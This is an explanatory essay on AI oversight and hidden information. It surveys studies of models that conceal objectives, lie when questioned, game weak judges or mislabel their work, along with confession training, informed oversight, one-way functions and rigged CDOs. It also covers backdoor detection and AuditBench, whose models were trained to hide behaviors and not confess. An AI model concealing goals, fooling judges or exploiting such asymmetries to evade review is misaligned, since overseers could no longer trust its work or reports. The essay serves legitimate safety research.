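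*Spilling the Beans* (2025) is hard to reconcile with the explanation that models fail to report what they put into their output because they don't know. Researchers instructed models to pursue a hidden objective alongside the user's task without getting caught, and then questioned them. The objective was in the models' instructions, so it was available to them throughout. Before any further training, the models lied, and questioning them detected no hidden objectives, which gave an F1 score of 0. (F1 combines the share of hidden objectives a method finds with the share of its accusations that are right, and 1 is perfect.) The researchers then trained the models to make occasional factual mistakes and admit them when asked. This training had nothing to do with hidden objectives, but the F1 score rose to 0.98, and the models revealed between 28% and 100% of the details of their objectives.

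OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to produce a second output, the confession, after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, reports whether it followed each one and why, and notes any uncertain judgments. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. Admitting a violation cannot lower the reward for the main answer, so training gives the model no incentive to hide one.

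In one example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. In its private reasoning, it noted that exact counts would be hard and that it should approximate. It then labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", although the counts were wrong, and admitted in its confession that it had not complied. The model seems to have known while writing that the labels were unreliable, but its confession also rests on recounting the words, which any reviewer could do. A correct confession may come from memory, from inspecting the finished text, or from both, and OpenAI's figures do not separate these sources. Confessions also remained effective when the model wrote its main answer without reasoning first, so they don't depend on having a written plan to look up.

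OpenAI tested the model on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts, broken instructions and scheming (pursuing a goal while hiding it). On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then did not confess was 4.4%. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions, so the share of violations that went unconfessed must be larger. It would be 22% if the model had broken its instructions in a fifth of all cases, and 8.8% if it had done so in half.

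In another experiment, OpenAI trained the model against a weak judge that it could fool. As the model learned to exploit the judge, the true quality of its main answers fell, but its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed in nearly 100% of the cases where it had not complied, even though the judge of its confessions was just as easy to fool. Apparently, confessing honestly was an easier way to earn the reward than fooling that judge too.

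According to OpenAI, almost all the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or from mistakes that the model did not realize it had made. If so, confessions fail mainly when the model does not know what it did wrong. We would then expect a confession to reveal a stop date that the model deliberately wrote into a payroll program, but to miss an endless loop that it wrote by accident. OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept with imperfect accuracy.

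The method also relies on OpenAI's assumption that a true account is generally easier to produce than a false one that would convince the judge. Training doesn't require telling the judge whether the model really complied, because the judge rewards accounts that are well supported by evidence. The assumption is reasonable for a letter whose words the judge can count. But for a hidden property, such as a program's stop date, the judge might have nothing to check a false account against.

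## How a weaker author can know what a stronger reviewer cannot find out

A judge that has nothing to check an account against may need more than greater ability. Research on AI oversight often treats ability as what decides whether oversight works. For example, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), which is concerned with weaker AI systems supervising stronger ones, models oversight as a game between players of unequal capability and expresses the chance of success as a function of both players' capabilities. In a 2016 blog post on the informed oversight problem, Paul Christiano described a difficulty that remains even when the reviewer is the stronger side.

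### The informed oversight problem

Agent A, the author, receives a task $x$ and produces an output $y$. Agent B, the reviewer, looks at both and returns a reward used to train A. The training aims to make A maximize the output's real value, $U(x, y)$, as well as its abilities allow.

Christiano supposes that B is smarter and better informed than A, and would give a better answer than A to any question about the output. It seems to follow that A cannot know of a flaw that B would miss, so A does best by doing good work. In a research agenda for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Taylor et al. (2016) say that one of the key assumptions behind training AI systems on human approval is that a smarter agent, given time to think, can oversee a simpler one.

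But B gives better answers only to the questions that somebody asks. While producing $y$, A can come across facts that B never sees and has no reason to ask about. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, retells Christiano's main example. A has to write an original critical analysis of some topic, using a library so large that B can look at only a small fraction of the books when it sets the reward. A could copy the analysis from one of them. B would recognize the copying at once if it had that book open, but it can't tell from the analysis which book to open. If B reads $k$ of the library's $N$ books at random, its chance of opening the right one is $k/N$, which is 1% for 100 books out of 10,000.

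Taylor et al. give the example of a system trained on human novels to write new ones. The system may be much less intelligent than its human reviewer and still be able to plagiarize a novel. Simple rewriting could defeat a text search, even though a person comparing the two novels side by side would easily see the resemblance. If copying takes less effort than writing and earns the same reward, training may well favor it, even if the system has no desire to deceive anyone.

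A's advantage here is limited to knowing whether it copied, and from where. Even if A wrote the analysis honestly, it doesn't know that the result is original. Saunders points out that A may not have time to look at every book, so its work might closely resemble one it never opened. B, who has read more, could be the better judge of originality.

Christiano's problem also requires A's inner workings to be opaque to B. Otherwise, as a commenter on *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* notes, B could get a list of the books A consulted and read only those. That list would be a large part of the design record. Opacity is a reasonable assumption for neural networks, which even their trainers mostly cannot interpret.

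Christiano's toy model replaces the library with an oracle, a function $O$ that both agents can consult but not look inside. Each consultation is a query, and each agent can make only a limited number of them. Given the task $x$, A can cheat by choosing a string $z$ and answering $O(zxx)$, the oracle's output for $z$ followed by two copies of $x$. This costs one query. The answer looks like any random string, so it passes B's check unless B happens to query the same $z$. If $z$ has $n$ bits and B makes $q$ guesses, the chance of that is at most

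$$\frac{q}{2^n}$$

which is the library formula with $2^n$ books. For a $z$ of 100 bits, a trillion queries would give B less than one chance in a billion billion. Here B's greater intelligence is no help at all, because a random function has no pattern for it to find.

### One-way functions

Real functions are not oracles, since anyone can read their definitions and look for shortcuts. Cryptographers nevertheless believe that some public functions are very hard to work backward through. A *one-way function* is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. More exactly, a computer can evaluate $f$ in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length $n$, and every efficient method $M$ for reversing $f$ almost always fails on random inputs. For every constant $c$, once $n$ is large enough,

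$$\Pr_x\big[f(M(f(x))) = f(x)\big] < \frac{1}{n^c}$$

The method does not have to find the original $x$. Any input with the same output would count as a success.

Arbital uses a one-way function $O$ to make the informed oversight problem easier to analyze. Suppose the reviewer wants a string of bits that equals $O(111x)$ for some $x$, so that the input begins with three ones. The author can easily make such a string, but even a reviewer smarter than the author cannot tell whether a given string is one.

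Arbital suggests using SHA-256, a standard function that turns an input of almost any length into 256 bits, as $O$. Taken literally, this does not quite work, because if $x$ can be any length, there are so many more inputs than outputs that practically every 256-bit string probably qualifies. The example is cleaner with a one-way *permutation* on 256-bit strings, which is a one-way function in which every string is the output of exactly one input.

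Of the $2^{256}$ inputs, $2^{253}$ begin with 111, so exactly one output in eight qualifies. The author chooses the other 253 bits, evaluates $O$ once and hands over the result, $y$. A reviewer who thinks the author picked the input at random will put the chance that $y$ qualifies at 1/8. As with the payroll program, the reviewer will give good and bad versions the same score.

The reviewer could search by brute force, evaluating $O$ on every input that begins with 111 until one produces $y$. That could take up to $2^{253}$ (about $1.4 \times 10^{76}$) evaluations. A computer that made a billion billion evaluations a second would need around $5 \times 10^{50}$ years, and one a million times faster would still need around $5 \times 10^{44}$ years. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, which searches in roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, would still need about $10^{38}$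 steps.

The author is no better than the reviewer at reversing $O$. If it lost its note of $x$, it could not work out the input from $y$, though it might remember having started with 111. A fresh copy of the author that received only $y$ would know nothing about the prefix. The design record here is just the 253 bits, and a reviewer who had them could confirm the prefix by evaluating $O$ once.

All this assumes that the output does not leak the prefix, but a one-way function can leak it. For example, we can extend a one-way permutation on 253 bits to 256 bits by adding three bits to the front of the input and copying them unchanged to the front of the output. The new function is as hard to invert as the original, but a reviewer can read the prefix from the first three bits of $y$.

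Leaks can be less obvious than that. One well-known candidate for a one-way function takes a large prime $p$ and a suitable number $g$, and lets $f(x)$ be the remainder when $g^x$ is divided by $p$. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover $x$ on an ordinary computer when $p$ is large enough. But anyone can find out whether $x$ is even by raising the output to the power $(p-1)/2$ and dividing by $p$ again, because the remainder is 1 exactly when $x$ is even. With $p = 11$ and $g = 2$, $f(6) = 9$, because 64 leaves a remainder of 9. Then $9^5$ is 59,049, which leaves a remainder of 1, so $x$ is even. It is much harder to find out whether $x$ lies in the upper or lower half of its range. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali showed in the 1980s that anyone who could guess this appreciably better than chance could recover all of $x$. An author would therefore gain no advantage over a reviewer who knew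 some number theory by hiding a property in whether $x$ is even, but would gain one by hiding it in which half of the range $x$ lies in.

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved in 1989 that a small change to any one-way function gives it a hidden bit of this kind. So if one-way permutations exist, there are outputs with a definite property that the author knows but no efficient reviewer can guess much better than chance.

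The $2^{253}$ figure is also an upper limit, because a reviewer may know a faster method than brute force. In 2019, researchers recovered $x$ from the function above for a 795-bit prime, so a 256-bit prime would offer little protection. An author with outdated knowledge of which functions are hard to reverse could think it had hidden a property that a better-informed reviewer would find.

### Proofs of good work and proofs of bad work

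The string that must equal $O(111x)$ is easier to deal with than it first appears. A comment on Arbital's page points out that the author can justify its answer, and that the reviewer can easily give it a reason to. The reviewer announces that it will reward only strings that come with their $x$, then evaluates $O$ once to check. An author who made a good string already has the proof and loses nothing by handing it over. The same is true of someone who fills in part of a Sudoku and can show the completed grid.

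Arbital's other case reverses the requirement. The reviewer wants a string that does *not* equal $O(111x)$ for any short $x$, and the author is supposed to produce one by choosing bits at random. Let $O$ have outputs of 256 bits, as SHA-256 does, and let "short" mean 125 bits. There are at most $2^{125}$ bad strings among $2^{256}$, so the chance that a random string is bad is at most

$$\frac{2^{125}}{2^{256}} = 2^{-131}$$

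An honest author can therefore be practically certain that its string is good. But it has no evidence to give the reviewer, because choosing bits at random leaves no trace in them. A dishonest author picks $x$, evaluates $O$ once and hands over a bad string. The value $x$ is a short proof that the string is bad, but the author would lose its reward by revealing it. To rule out a bad string without help, the reviewer would have to try all $2^{125}$ (about $4 \times 10^{37}$) values of $x$.

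This case depends on the function having far more possible outputs than short inputs. If the function were a permutation, an honest author could choose an input beginning with 000 and show it to the reviewer. Since no other input gives the same output, showing it would prove that the string was good.

A reviewer could reject everything that comes without a proof. This policy is sensible and does no harm to an honest author when the string must equal $O(111x)$, but when the string must differ from $O(111x)$, it would reject all honest work along with the bad. If the reviewer instead accepted strings that no one has shown to be bad, it would accept nearly every string that a dishonest author made.

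Most of the cases that worry people are of this second sort. A reviewer can prove plagiarism by putting the source next to the copy, but has no comparable way to prove that a novel resembles nothing in the library. One run of the payroll program with the clock set to 31 March would prove that it stops on that date, while a successful run on any other date proves very little about the remaining dates. Similarly, an author who hid a message in a picture could prove it by revealing the message, but an innocent author has nothing to reveal that would prove there is no message.

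The line between the two sorts is not fixed, though. If a programmer also writes a mathematical proof that the program runs normally on every date, the reviewer can check the proof. The reviewer can then insist on such proofs, as it could with the strings that must equal $O(111x)$. This works only for properties that someone can state exactly, such as running on every date, which probably excludes being an original analysis.

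The comment on Arbital's page adds that realistic settings will have many arguments on both sides. It suggests treating the problem as how to get the author to supply the arguments against its own work. OpenAI's confessions are meant to do this by ensuring that an admission cannot lower the reward for the main answer.

### Professor Grouse and young Gauss

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would settle the most famous open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. P is roughly the class of problems computers can solve efficiently, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions they can check efficiently. If the two classes were equal, a reviewer able to check a short proof could also find it.

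Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes five ways the world might be, given what mathematicians had proved, and illustrates them with a story. In a well-known anecdote, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss's teacher told the class to add up the numbers from 1 to 100, and Gauss did it almost at once. In Impagliazzo's sequel, the teacher, Professor Grouse, becomes obsessed with humiliating Gauss by giving him a problem he cannot solve. Grouse later has to present the answer to the class, so he can only use problems with short answers that are easy to check. Like Christiano's author, Grouse is less able than the person he faces but chooses what that person has to look at.

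In Algorithmica, the world where P equals NP or something close to it holds, Grouse has no chance, because Gauss can turn any method of checking an answer into a method of finding one. A reviewer there could find the $x$ behind a string or establish that none exists, so it could handle both of Arbital's cases.

Heuristica is a world where hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to come up with a problem that Gauss could not solve in a day, and a year for one that Gauss could not solve in a month. Impagliazzo also imagines a case in which solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up. In that case, an author could hide something that takes a reviewer more work to find than it took the author to hide, but not astronomically more, as a one-way function would require.

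Impagliazzo thinks Pessiland is the worst of the five worlds. It has plenty of hard problems, and Grouse can produce them easily, but there are no one-way functions. Gauss can't solve the problems, but neither can Grouse, so he has no answer to show the class. If Grouse had a method that turned coin tosses into a hard problem together with its answer, the function from the coin tosses to the problem would be easy to compute, so in Pessiland Gauss could reverse it. He would find coin tosses that could have produced the problem, run Grouse's method on them and read off the answer.

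The same reasoning applies to hidden properties. In Pessiland, a reviewer who knew how an author worked could start from the finished artifact, recover choices that would have led to it, and infer from them what the author had built in. Authors could still make things that nobody understood. Much like Grouse in Pessiland, a programmer who searched for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem in 1960 had a hard question but didn't know the answer. An author who creates a hard question about an artifact has an authorship advantage only if they also know the answer.

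In Minicrypt, one-way functions exist, so Grouse wins. He picks $x$, computes $y = f(x)$ and asks Gauss to find any input that gives $y$. Grouse already knows an answer because he started with $x$. An author who writes $O(111x)$ does the same. One-way functions also give *pseudorandom generators*, which turn a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. This also covers forbidden strings, because an author who uses the generator knows that the string came from a short input, while the reviewer can't tell it from a truly random one.

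The last world, Cryptomania, adds public-key cryptography, which lets two people agree on a secret while everyone listens. Grouse and a favorite student could choose a problem by talking in front of the whole class, and both would know the answer while Gauss did not. An author needs this only to share a hidden property with someone else while the reviewer listens, since Minicrypt is enough for a property the author keeps to itself.

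Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world as far as anyone knew, but he called the existence of public-key cryptography "fragile at best". In 1995, all the known public-key schemes relied on the difficulty of a few problems in number theory, and Peter Shor had just shown that a quantum computer could solve them. Cryptographers have since found schemes based on other problems, and the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology published its first standards for these in 2024. The existence of one-way functions is better supported, because there are many unrelated candidates and only one of them has to be hard to reverse. The evidence is still that many capable people have tried to reverse these functions and failed. This is good evidence, but it covers only the attacks people have found so far, and a much more capable reviewer might find others.

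### Limited time and attention

Most of what real authors know and reviewers do not is unrelated to cryptography. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017) explains that plagiarism can be easier to commit than to detect, because detection often means searching through many more texts than the author used. The author's advantage depends on the reviewer's limited time and attention, and it shrinks as the reviewer gets more of either. In the library of 10,000 books, a reviewer who reads twice as many is twice as likely to catch the copying, and one who reads them all is certain to have read the copied book.

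The author in the oracle model can also respond to a faster reviewer by adding bits to $z$, whereas the plagiarist cannot add books to the library. Each extra bit takes the author almost no work and doubles the reviewer's search. If the reviewer's computers became a million billion times faster, fifty more bits would make the search take about as long as before.

Impagliazzo gives a precise way to state the difference. In the theory he describes, which Levin founded, a problem is easy on average if the person posing it has at most a *polynomial* advantage over the person solving it, meaning that solving a hard case takes at most some fixed power of the work the poser spent finding it. An author's advantage from limited attention is polynomial, while a one-way function puts the reviewer's work beyond any fixed power of the author's. A polynomial advantage can still be large. If checking took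 the cube of the author's effort, a thousand steps by the author would mean a billion for the reviewer, which a computer could easily manage but a person reading line by line could not.

Taylor et al. distinguish informed oversight from *scalable oversight*, which they describe as supervising AI systems when human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight is supposed to be difficult even when feedback is inexpensive. Their novel and Christiano's library are weak evidence for this, because a reviewer who could give unlimited inexpensive feedback would read every book. The examples are also less persuasive than they were in 2016, because a program with an index of the library can now find copied sentences in seconds. The one-way functions are stronger evidence, because they show that the problem would remain even if the reviewer had enormously more resources.

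The payroll program gives its author only a modest advantage, which a reviewer with much more computing power or patience could overcome. Ten years contain about 3,650 dates, and a computer could run the program on all of them in an afternoon. If the stop also depended on the hour of the day and on whether the firm had a particular number of employees, up to 1,000, there would be about 88 million combinations, which is still not many for a computer. A reviewer who read the code carefully could also find the line that checks the date.

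With a one-way function, no realistic increase in computing power would let the reviewer find out what the author knows. But a string equal to $O(111x)$ does nothing by itself. The first three bits of its input make nobody better or worse off unless someone has also made a program, contract or machine whose behavior depends on such facts.

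## Hidden properties in contracts, code and trained models

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a contract that pays only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole percentage, is the last digit of one of the factors of a given 1,000-digit number. The seller makes the number by multiplying two large primes. Since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes on an ordinary computer, even a large investment bank would have no idea what to pay for the contract.

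In a small example, suppose the number is 39,888,977, which is 7,019 × 5,683. The seller knows that these factors end in 9 and 3, so, ignoring 1 and the number itself, the contract pays if unemployment is 9% or 3%. A buyer who could not factor the number would still know that the product of the last digits must end in 7, so the digits are either 3 and 9 or 1 and 7. If unemployment is likely to be 3%, the contract is probably worth either the full payout or nothing, and the buyer cannot tell which. If the buyer forecasts unemployment as well as the seller does, the seller's advantage comes entirely from having made the number.

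Nobody trades contracts like this, but the main result of Arora and colleagues is that sellers could get a similar advantage from derivatives that banks do sell.

### Sorting bad mortgages into derivatives

A shorter article of the same title in *Communications of the ACM* starts from the "lemons problem" that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose a working used car is worth $1,000, one car in five is a worthless lemon, and only the sellers know which. A random car is then worth $800 to a buyer. Owners of good cars will not sell at that price, and buyers do not want the cars that remain. Trade becomes possible again if owners value good cars at $200 less than buyers do (a difference called the *lemon cost*), perhaps because they are moving away and need the cash.

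Banks that sell mortgages have the same problem, and one solution is a *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO). Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million the pool pays and keeps the rest. If borrowers default independently with a probability of 10%, the buyer has less than one chance in a thousand of losing anything. If the bank knows that the true rate is 15%, the whole pool is worth $5 million less than the buyer thinks, but the buyer's share is worth only about $150,000 less, so the buyer hardly needs to know what the bank knows. (At the 15% rate, the buyer's share would pay in full about 93% of the time, not about 99.9% as the article says.)

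Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that a single CDO over a large pool can nearly eliminate the lemon cost. Arora and colleagues consider a bank with so many mortgages that it has to sell many CDOs and can therefore choose which mortgages go into each.

In their model, the mortgages belong to $N$ classes, based on things like region and credit score. Mortgages in good classes default half the time, and those in lemon classes always default. Everyone can see which mortgages each CDO contains, but only the bank knows which classes are lemons. In the simplest version, a CDO pays a fixed sum unless too many of its $D$ mortgages default, in which case it pays nothing. If $t$ of the mortgages are lemons, the expected number of defaults is

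$$t + \frac{D-t}{2} = \frac{D+t}{2}$$

and the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{D}/2$. With 10,000 mortgages and no lemons, we would expect 5,000 defaults, give or take 50. A CDO that fails above 5,150 defaults would then fail about once in 700 times. If the bank puts in 600 lemons, only 6% of the pool, the expected number rises to 5,300 and the CDO fails about 999 times in 1,000. The bank therefore gains by concentrating its lemons in some of the CDOs, which Arora and colleagues call a booby trap. If it spread them evenly, each CDO could absorb its share.

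A buyer can picture the CDOs and mortgage classes as a graph, with a dot for each CDO and each class, and a line wherever a CDO contains a mortgage from a class. A booby trap is a group of CDOs and a group of classes with more lines between them than chance would produce, which computer scientists call a dense subgraph. Large ones practically never occur in random pools, so finding one would reveal the rigging even to a buyer who did not know which classes were lemons. A buyer with unlimited computing power could check every possible group of classes, but with 1,000 classes, of which 100 are lemons, there are more than $10^{139}$ groups. Faster methods catch some booby traps, but Arora and colleagues identify a wide range of sizes for which no known efficient method works.

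Unlike the seller with the 1,000-digit number, the bank has a forecasting advantage, which it makes much more valuable by choosing how to group the mortgages. Under the world-model test, the buyer would learn everything the bank knows about mortgages, including which classes are lemons. The buyer could then count the lemons in each CDO and find the booby trap in minutes.

### The cost to buyers and honest sellers

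The cost of the rigging depends on the type of contract. Below, $M$ is the number of CDOs, and selling $n$ lemon classes directly costs $n$. The formulas omit constant factors.

| What the buyer gets | Lemon cost with random pools | Lemon cost with rigged pools |
|---|---|---|
| The mortgages themselves | $n$ | $n$ |
| CDOs that pay all or nothing | $nN/(M\sqrt{D})$ | $n\sqrt{N/M}$ |
| Ordinary CDOs, where losses reduce the payout gradually | $nN/(MD)$ | $n\sqrt{N/(MD)}$ |
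| An all-or-nothing CDO built from all-or-nothing CDOs | About 0 | $N/4$, nearly the whole payout |

With a million classes and 100,000 CDOs of 10,000 mortgages each, all-or-nothing CDOs reduce the lemon cost to about a tenth of $n$ if the pools are random, but raise it to about three times $n$ if the bank has rigged them. With ordinary CDOs, the cost is about 0.1% of $n$ for random pools and 3% for rigged ones, so even rigged ones protect the buyer better than buying the mortgages directly. The most alarming results are for all-or-nothing contracts. Arora and colleagues argue that these results are relevant because even a small loss can cause rating downgrades and lawsuits, so contracts that pay gradually on paper may not do so in practice.

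Honest sellers lose too, because buyers who can't check for a booby trap have to assume there is one. In an example, the seller values a dollar of assets at 90 cents in cash, and a tenth of its classes are lemons. It shows confidence in a contract by keeping part of it. Suppose the contract is worth $f$ but buyers think it could be worth as little as $f_0$. In DeMarzo's model, the seller then sells a fraction $(f/f_0)^{-10}$ and loses

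$$0.1 \times 0.9N - 0.1 f_0\left(\frac{f}{f_0}\right)^{-9}$$

compared with selling everything at its true value.

| Situation | $f_0$ | $f$ | Share sold | Seller's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No derivatives | $0.80N$ | $0.90N$ | 31% | 6.23% of $N$ |
| One CDO | $0.80N$ | $0.80N$ | 100% | 1% |
| Many CDOs, buyers with unlimited computing power | $0.75N$ | $0.76N$ | 88% | 2.34% |
| Many CDOs, real buyers | $0.60N$ | $0.80N$ | 6% | 8.54% |
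| Seller keeps everything | | | 0% | 9% |

With real buyers, the seller does worse than it would without derivatives and hardly better than if it sold nothing. Arora and colleagues assumed the values of $f_0$ and $f$ for the two cases with many CDOs, so the figures illustrate how doubt about rigging could stop trade but are not estimates for any real market.

### Assumptions and remedies

The result depends on the assumption that no efficient method can distinguish a random graph from one with a hidden dense subgraph of the right size. This assumption is more specialized than the one that P and NP differ, and fewer people have tried to disprove it. Cryptographers have taken it seriously enough to propose a version of it as a basis for encryption. A better algorithm for detecting these subgraphs would reduce how much rigging a bank could hide.

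The model also simplifies the mortgages by assuming that defaults in different classes are independent, that all the mortgages in a lemon class fail, and that an honest bank fills its pools at random. In practice, banks try to diversify their pools, and the timing of defaults matters. Arora and colleagues extend the result to a more realistic model of correlated defaults, but their formulas describe what happens as the numbers grow large and are hard to compare with real portfolios. Their paper does not show that any bank rigged its CDOs this way.

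A seller may benefit from choosing the assets even without a hard mathematical problem. In 2010 the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with a short-seller, who would profit if the assets lost value, to select particularly bad mortgages for a derivative called Abacus. According to the *Communications of the ACM* article, the buyers did not know how Goldman had selected the mortgages and lost almost $1 billion within months.

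Even after the defaults, buyers might not be able to prove that a bank had rigged its CDOs. If every mortgage in a lemon class fails, the lemon classes are easy to recognize afterward. But suppose the default rate is between 20% and 80% in a good class and between 50% and 80% in a lemon class. About half the good classes would then have default rates typical of lemons. Arora and colleagues show that finding the rigged CDOs could remain infeasible in such cases, given a further assumption about how hard the search is.

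Akerlof's used-car dealer can offer a warranty or show repair records. A bank has no comparable way to show that its CDOs are honest, because computer scientists know of no short proof that a graph lacks a dense subgraph. A contract could instead fine the seller if anyone finds a dense subgraph. But banks build pools under many constraints and could create one by accident, and a buyer who found it could collect the fine. If the fine equaled the contract's price, anyone who knew about the subgraph could wait to see how the mortgages performed before deciding whether to cancel the sale.

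Arora and colleagues also suggest that a trusted authority could supply public random numbers for assigning the mortgages. The bank could then no longer exploit its choice of grouping, though the constraints on real pools make this hard to do. Another remedy is to change how the payout depends on the mortgages. If it depends on a count of 10,000 defaults, a few hundred lemons can shift the outcome, and known methods can't detect so few. They say some other payout rules would require so many lemons that a buyer could find them. They claim this only for their simplified model and leave the construction to a later paper.

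### Complexity as evidence of quality

Avoiding complicated products would not help a buyer distinguish rigged CDOs from honest ones, because both can have the same number of mortgages, classes and links. In other markets, designers can make a product easier or harder to understand, and its complexity may then reveal something about its quality.

Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, model a designer who privately chooses whether a product is good or bad and whether to simplify or complicate it. If the consumer accepts the product, the designer earns more when it is bad. The consumer can see how complex the product is, but not whether the designer made it that way or the subject is difficult. The consumer then examines the product and judges it good or bad. This judgment is wrong with probability $\chi$, which rises with complexity and reaches one half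 for the most complex products.

Good designers can have a reason to complicate their products. Suppose the consumer initially thinks a product is 90% likely to be good and accepts anything that seems at least 50% likely to be good. If an examination suggests that the product is bad, the probability that it is good falls to

$$\frac{0.9\chi}{0.9\chi + 0.1(1-\chi)}$$

This assumes that good and bad products are equally complex, so the consumer can't infer quality from complexity itself. With an error rate of 5%, the probability that the product is good falls to 32%, and the consumer rejects it. With an error rate of 20%, the probability falls only to 69%, and the consumer still accepts it. A good designer therefore loses a sale 5% of the time by making the product simple, and never by making it complicated.

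The opposite happens with a suspicious consumer, who rejects anything too complicated to judge. A bad designer then has to simplify the product and hope the consumer makes a mistake in its favor.

In equilibrium, designers simplify both good and bad products when consumers are very suspicious, and complicate both when consumers are very trusting. Complexity is informative mainly between these extremes, where designers simplify good products and complicate bad ones. Designers are always at least as likely to complicate a bad product as a good one, so for a given designer and level of trust, complexity is either evidence against a product or no evidence at all.

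That rule does not hold when comparing designers. When a designer's interests become close enough to the consumer's, products become better and more complex, because the consumer trusts the designer and checks less. Higher demand makes products more complex but worse. Greater competition makes them better and simpler, since a consumer who can easily go elsewhere has less reason to accept a doubtful product. A reviewer who finds one author's work harder to follow than another's therefore can't tell which is better without knowing why the work is complex.

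Adding some trustworthy designers may not help. If the consumer cannot tell them apart from the others, the others make more bad products, and average quality stays the same at first. It improves only once there are so many trustworthy designers that all the others already make only bad products.

These results depend on checks being imperfect. If designers could make a product so simple that consumers were certain of its quality, every designer would make good, simple products. The results come from a theoretical model, though Asriyan and colleagues cite studies of financial products and Italian legislation that are consistent with parts of it. The model's most useful implication for reviewers is that their own policy affects what they receive, because approving whatever is too complicated to judge gives even honest authors a reason to make their work complicated.

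### Detecting planted behavior in programs

The programmer who set the payroll program to stop on 31 March wants it to look normal on every other date. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to study when a defender can detect such a change, called a backdoor. The attacker chooses an original program. A random input is then chosen as the trigger, and the attacker must produce an altered program that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the original program with a random input or the altered program with the trigger, and has to say which.

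The defender can read the whole program and doesn't have to search for the trigger. It is like a reviewer who looks at the payroll program on 31 March and only has to notice that something is wrong with how it handles that date.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If the attacker knew from the start that the trigger would be 31 March, it could choose an original program that stops on that date and alter it to stop on some other date instead. Whichever version the defender received, it would almost always see a program with one stop date being run on a date when it works, so it could only guess which version it had. Any guarantee from this game is weaker for real programmers, because they choose their own stop dates.

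With unlimited computing power, the defender's chances depend on how varied the possible programs are. The measure of this is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the programs can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. The defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension, and cannot do so otherwise. The winning strategy takes these steps:

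1. Run the program on a sample of random inputs, small enough that it probably contains none of the altered ones.
2. Use the results to predict what an ordinary program of this kind would answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat with new samples, and reject the program if most predictions disagree with its actual answer.

If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the attacker changes at most one input in a billion, the proof implies that this strategy fails less than twice in 100,000 games.

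But the prediction step in that proof takes exponential time. If an efficient method can learn the programs from examples, the defender can be efficient too by using that method instead. This result does not extend to programs in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a maker can plant behavior that no efficient test will detect, although a defender with unlimited computing power could. Christiano and colleagues prove this for general logic circuits of reasonable size.

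Some kinds of program, such as decision trees, are much easier to check. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, a random input has less than one chance in a million of needing 30 or more questions. If the attacker changes the answer on no more than one input in $2^{60}$, then either the original or the altered tree must ask at least 30 questions on the trigger. The original almost never does, because the trigger is random. The defender therefore only has to count the questions the tree asks about each input and reject the tree if it asks 30 or more.

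Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to cooperate during training and behave differently afterward. They call the analogy imperfect because such a system would not have a randomly chosen trigger. Using a learning algorithm to check the system would also be unsatisfying if a similar learning process had produced the problem. They are more hopeful about methods that examine how a program reaches its answer, such as counting the questions in a decision tree, but they know of few examples.

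They also note that in their hardest case, a defender with the attacker's secret key could easily find the trigger. The key is part of the design record, so the attacker has a clear advantage from having designed the trigger. Developers of AI systems have no such key, but they have the training data and a record of the training process, which might be enough to find a behavior hidden in the finished model.

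### Auditing models with hidden behavior

Researchers can also test detection directly by training a behavior into a model and asking someone else to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 such models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or having a secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained half the models on conversations that demonstrated the behavior and half on invented documents that described it. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to confess.

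The investigator, another AI model called Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model under investigation and, in most versions of the experiment, use one other tool. After a limited investigation, it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time, but its results varied widely between behaviors. It identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Some behaviors, such as flattery, were hidden only in that the model would not admit to them, and the investigator could observe them in ordinary conversation.

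The best tools used a separate AI model to write many varied prompts and collect the responses. One tool had the model under investigation continue ordinary text outside the usual chat format, and the investigator succeeded 58.0% of the time with it. Another had that model write the user's next message instead of its own, and the success rate was 53.2%. Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced this second technique in 2025. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these techniques helped no more than plain chat.

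Tools that read or changed the models' internal activations were less effective. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, but made almost no difference on the corresponding models trained on conversations. One tool, meant to push models toward honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence from a tool did not always help the investigator, which sometimes used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

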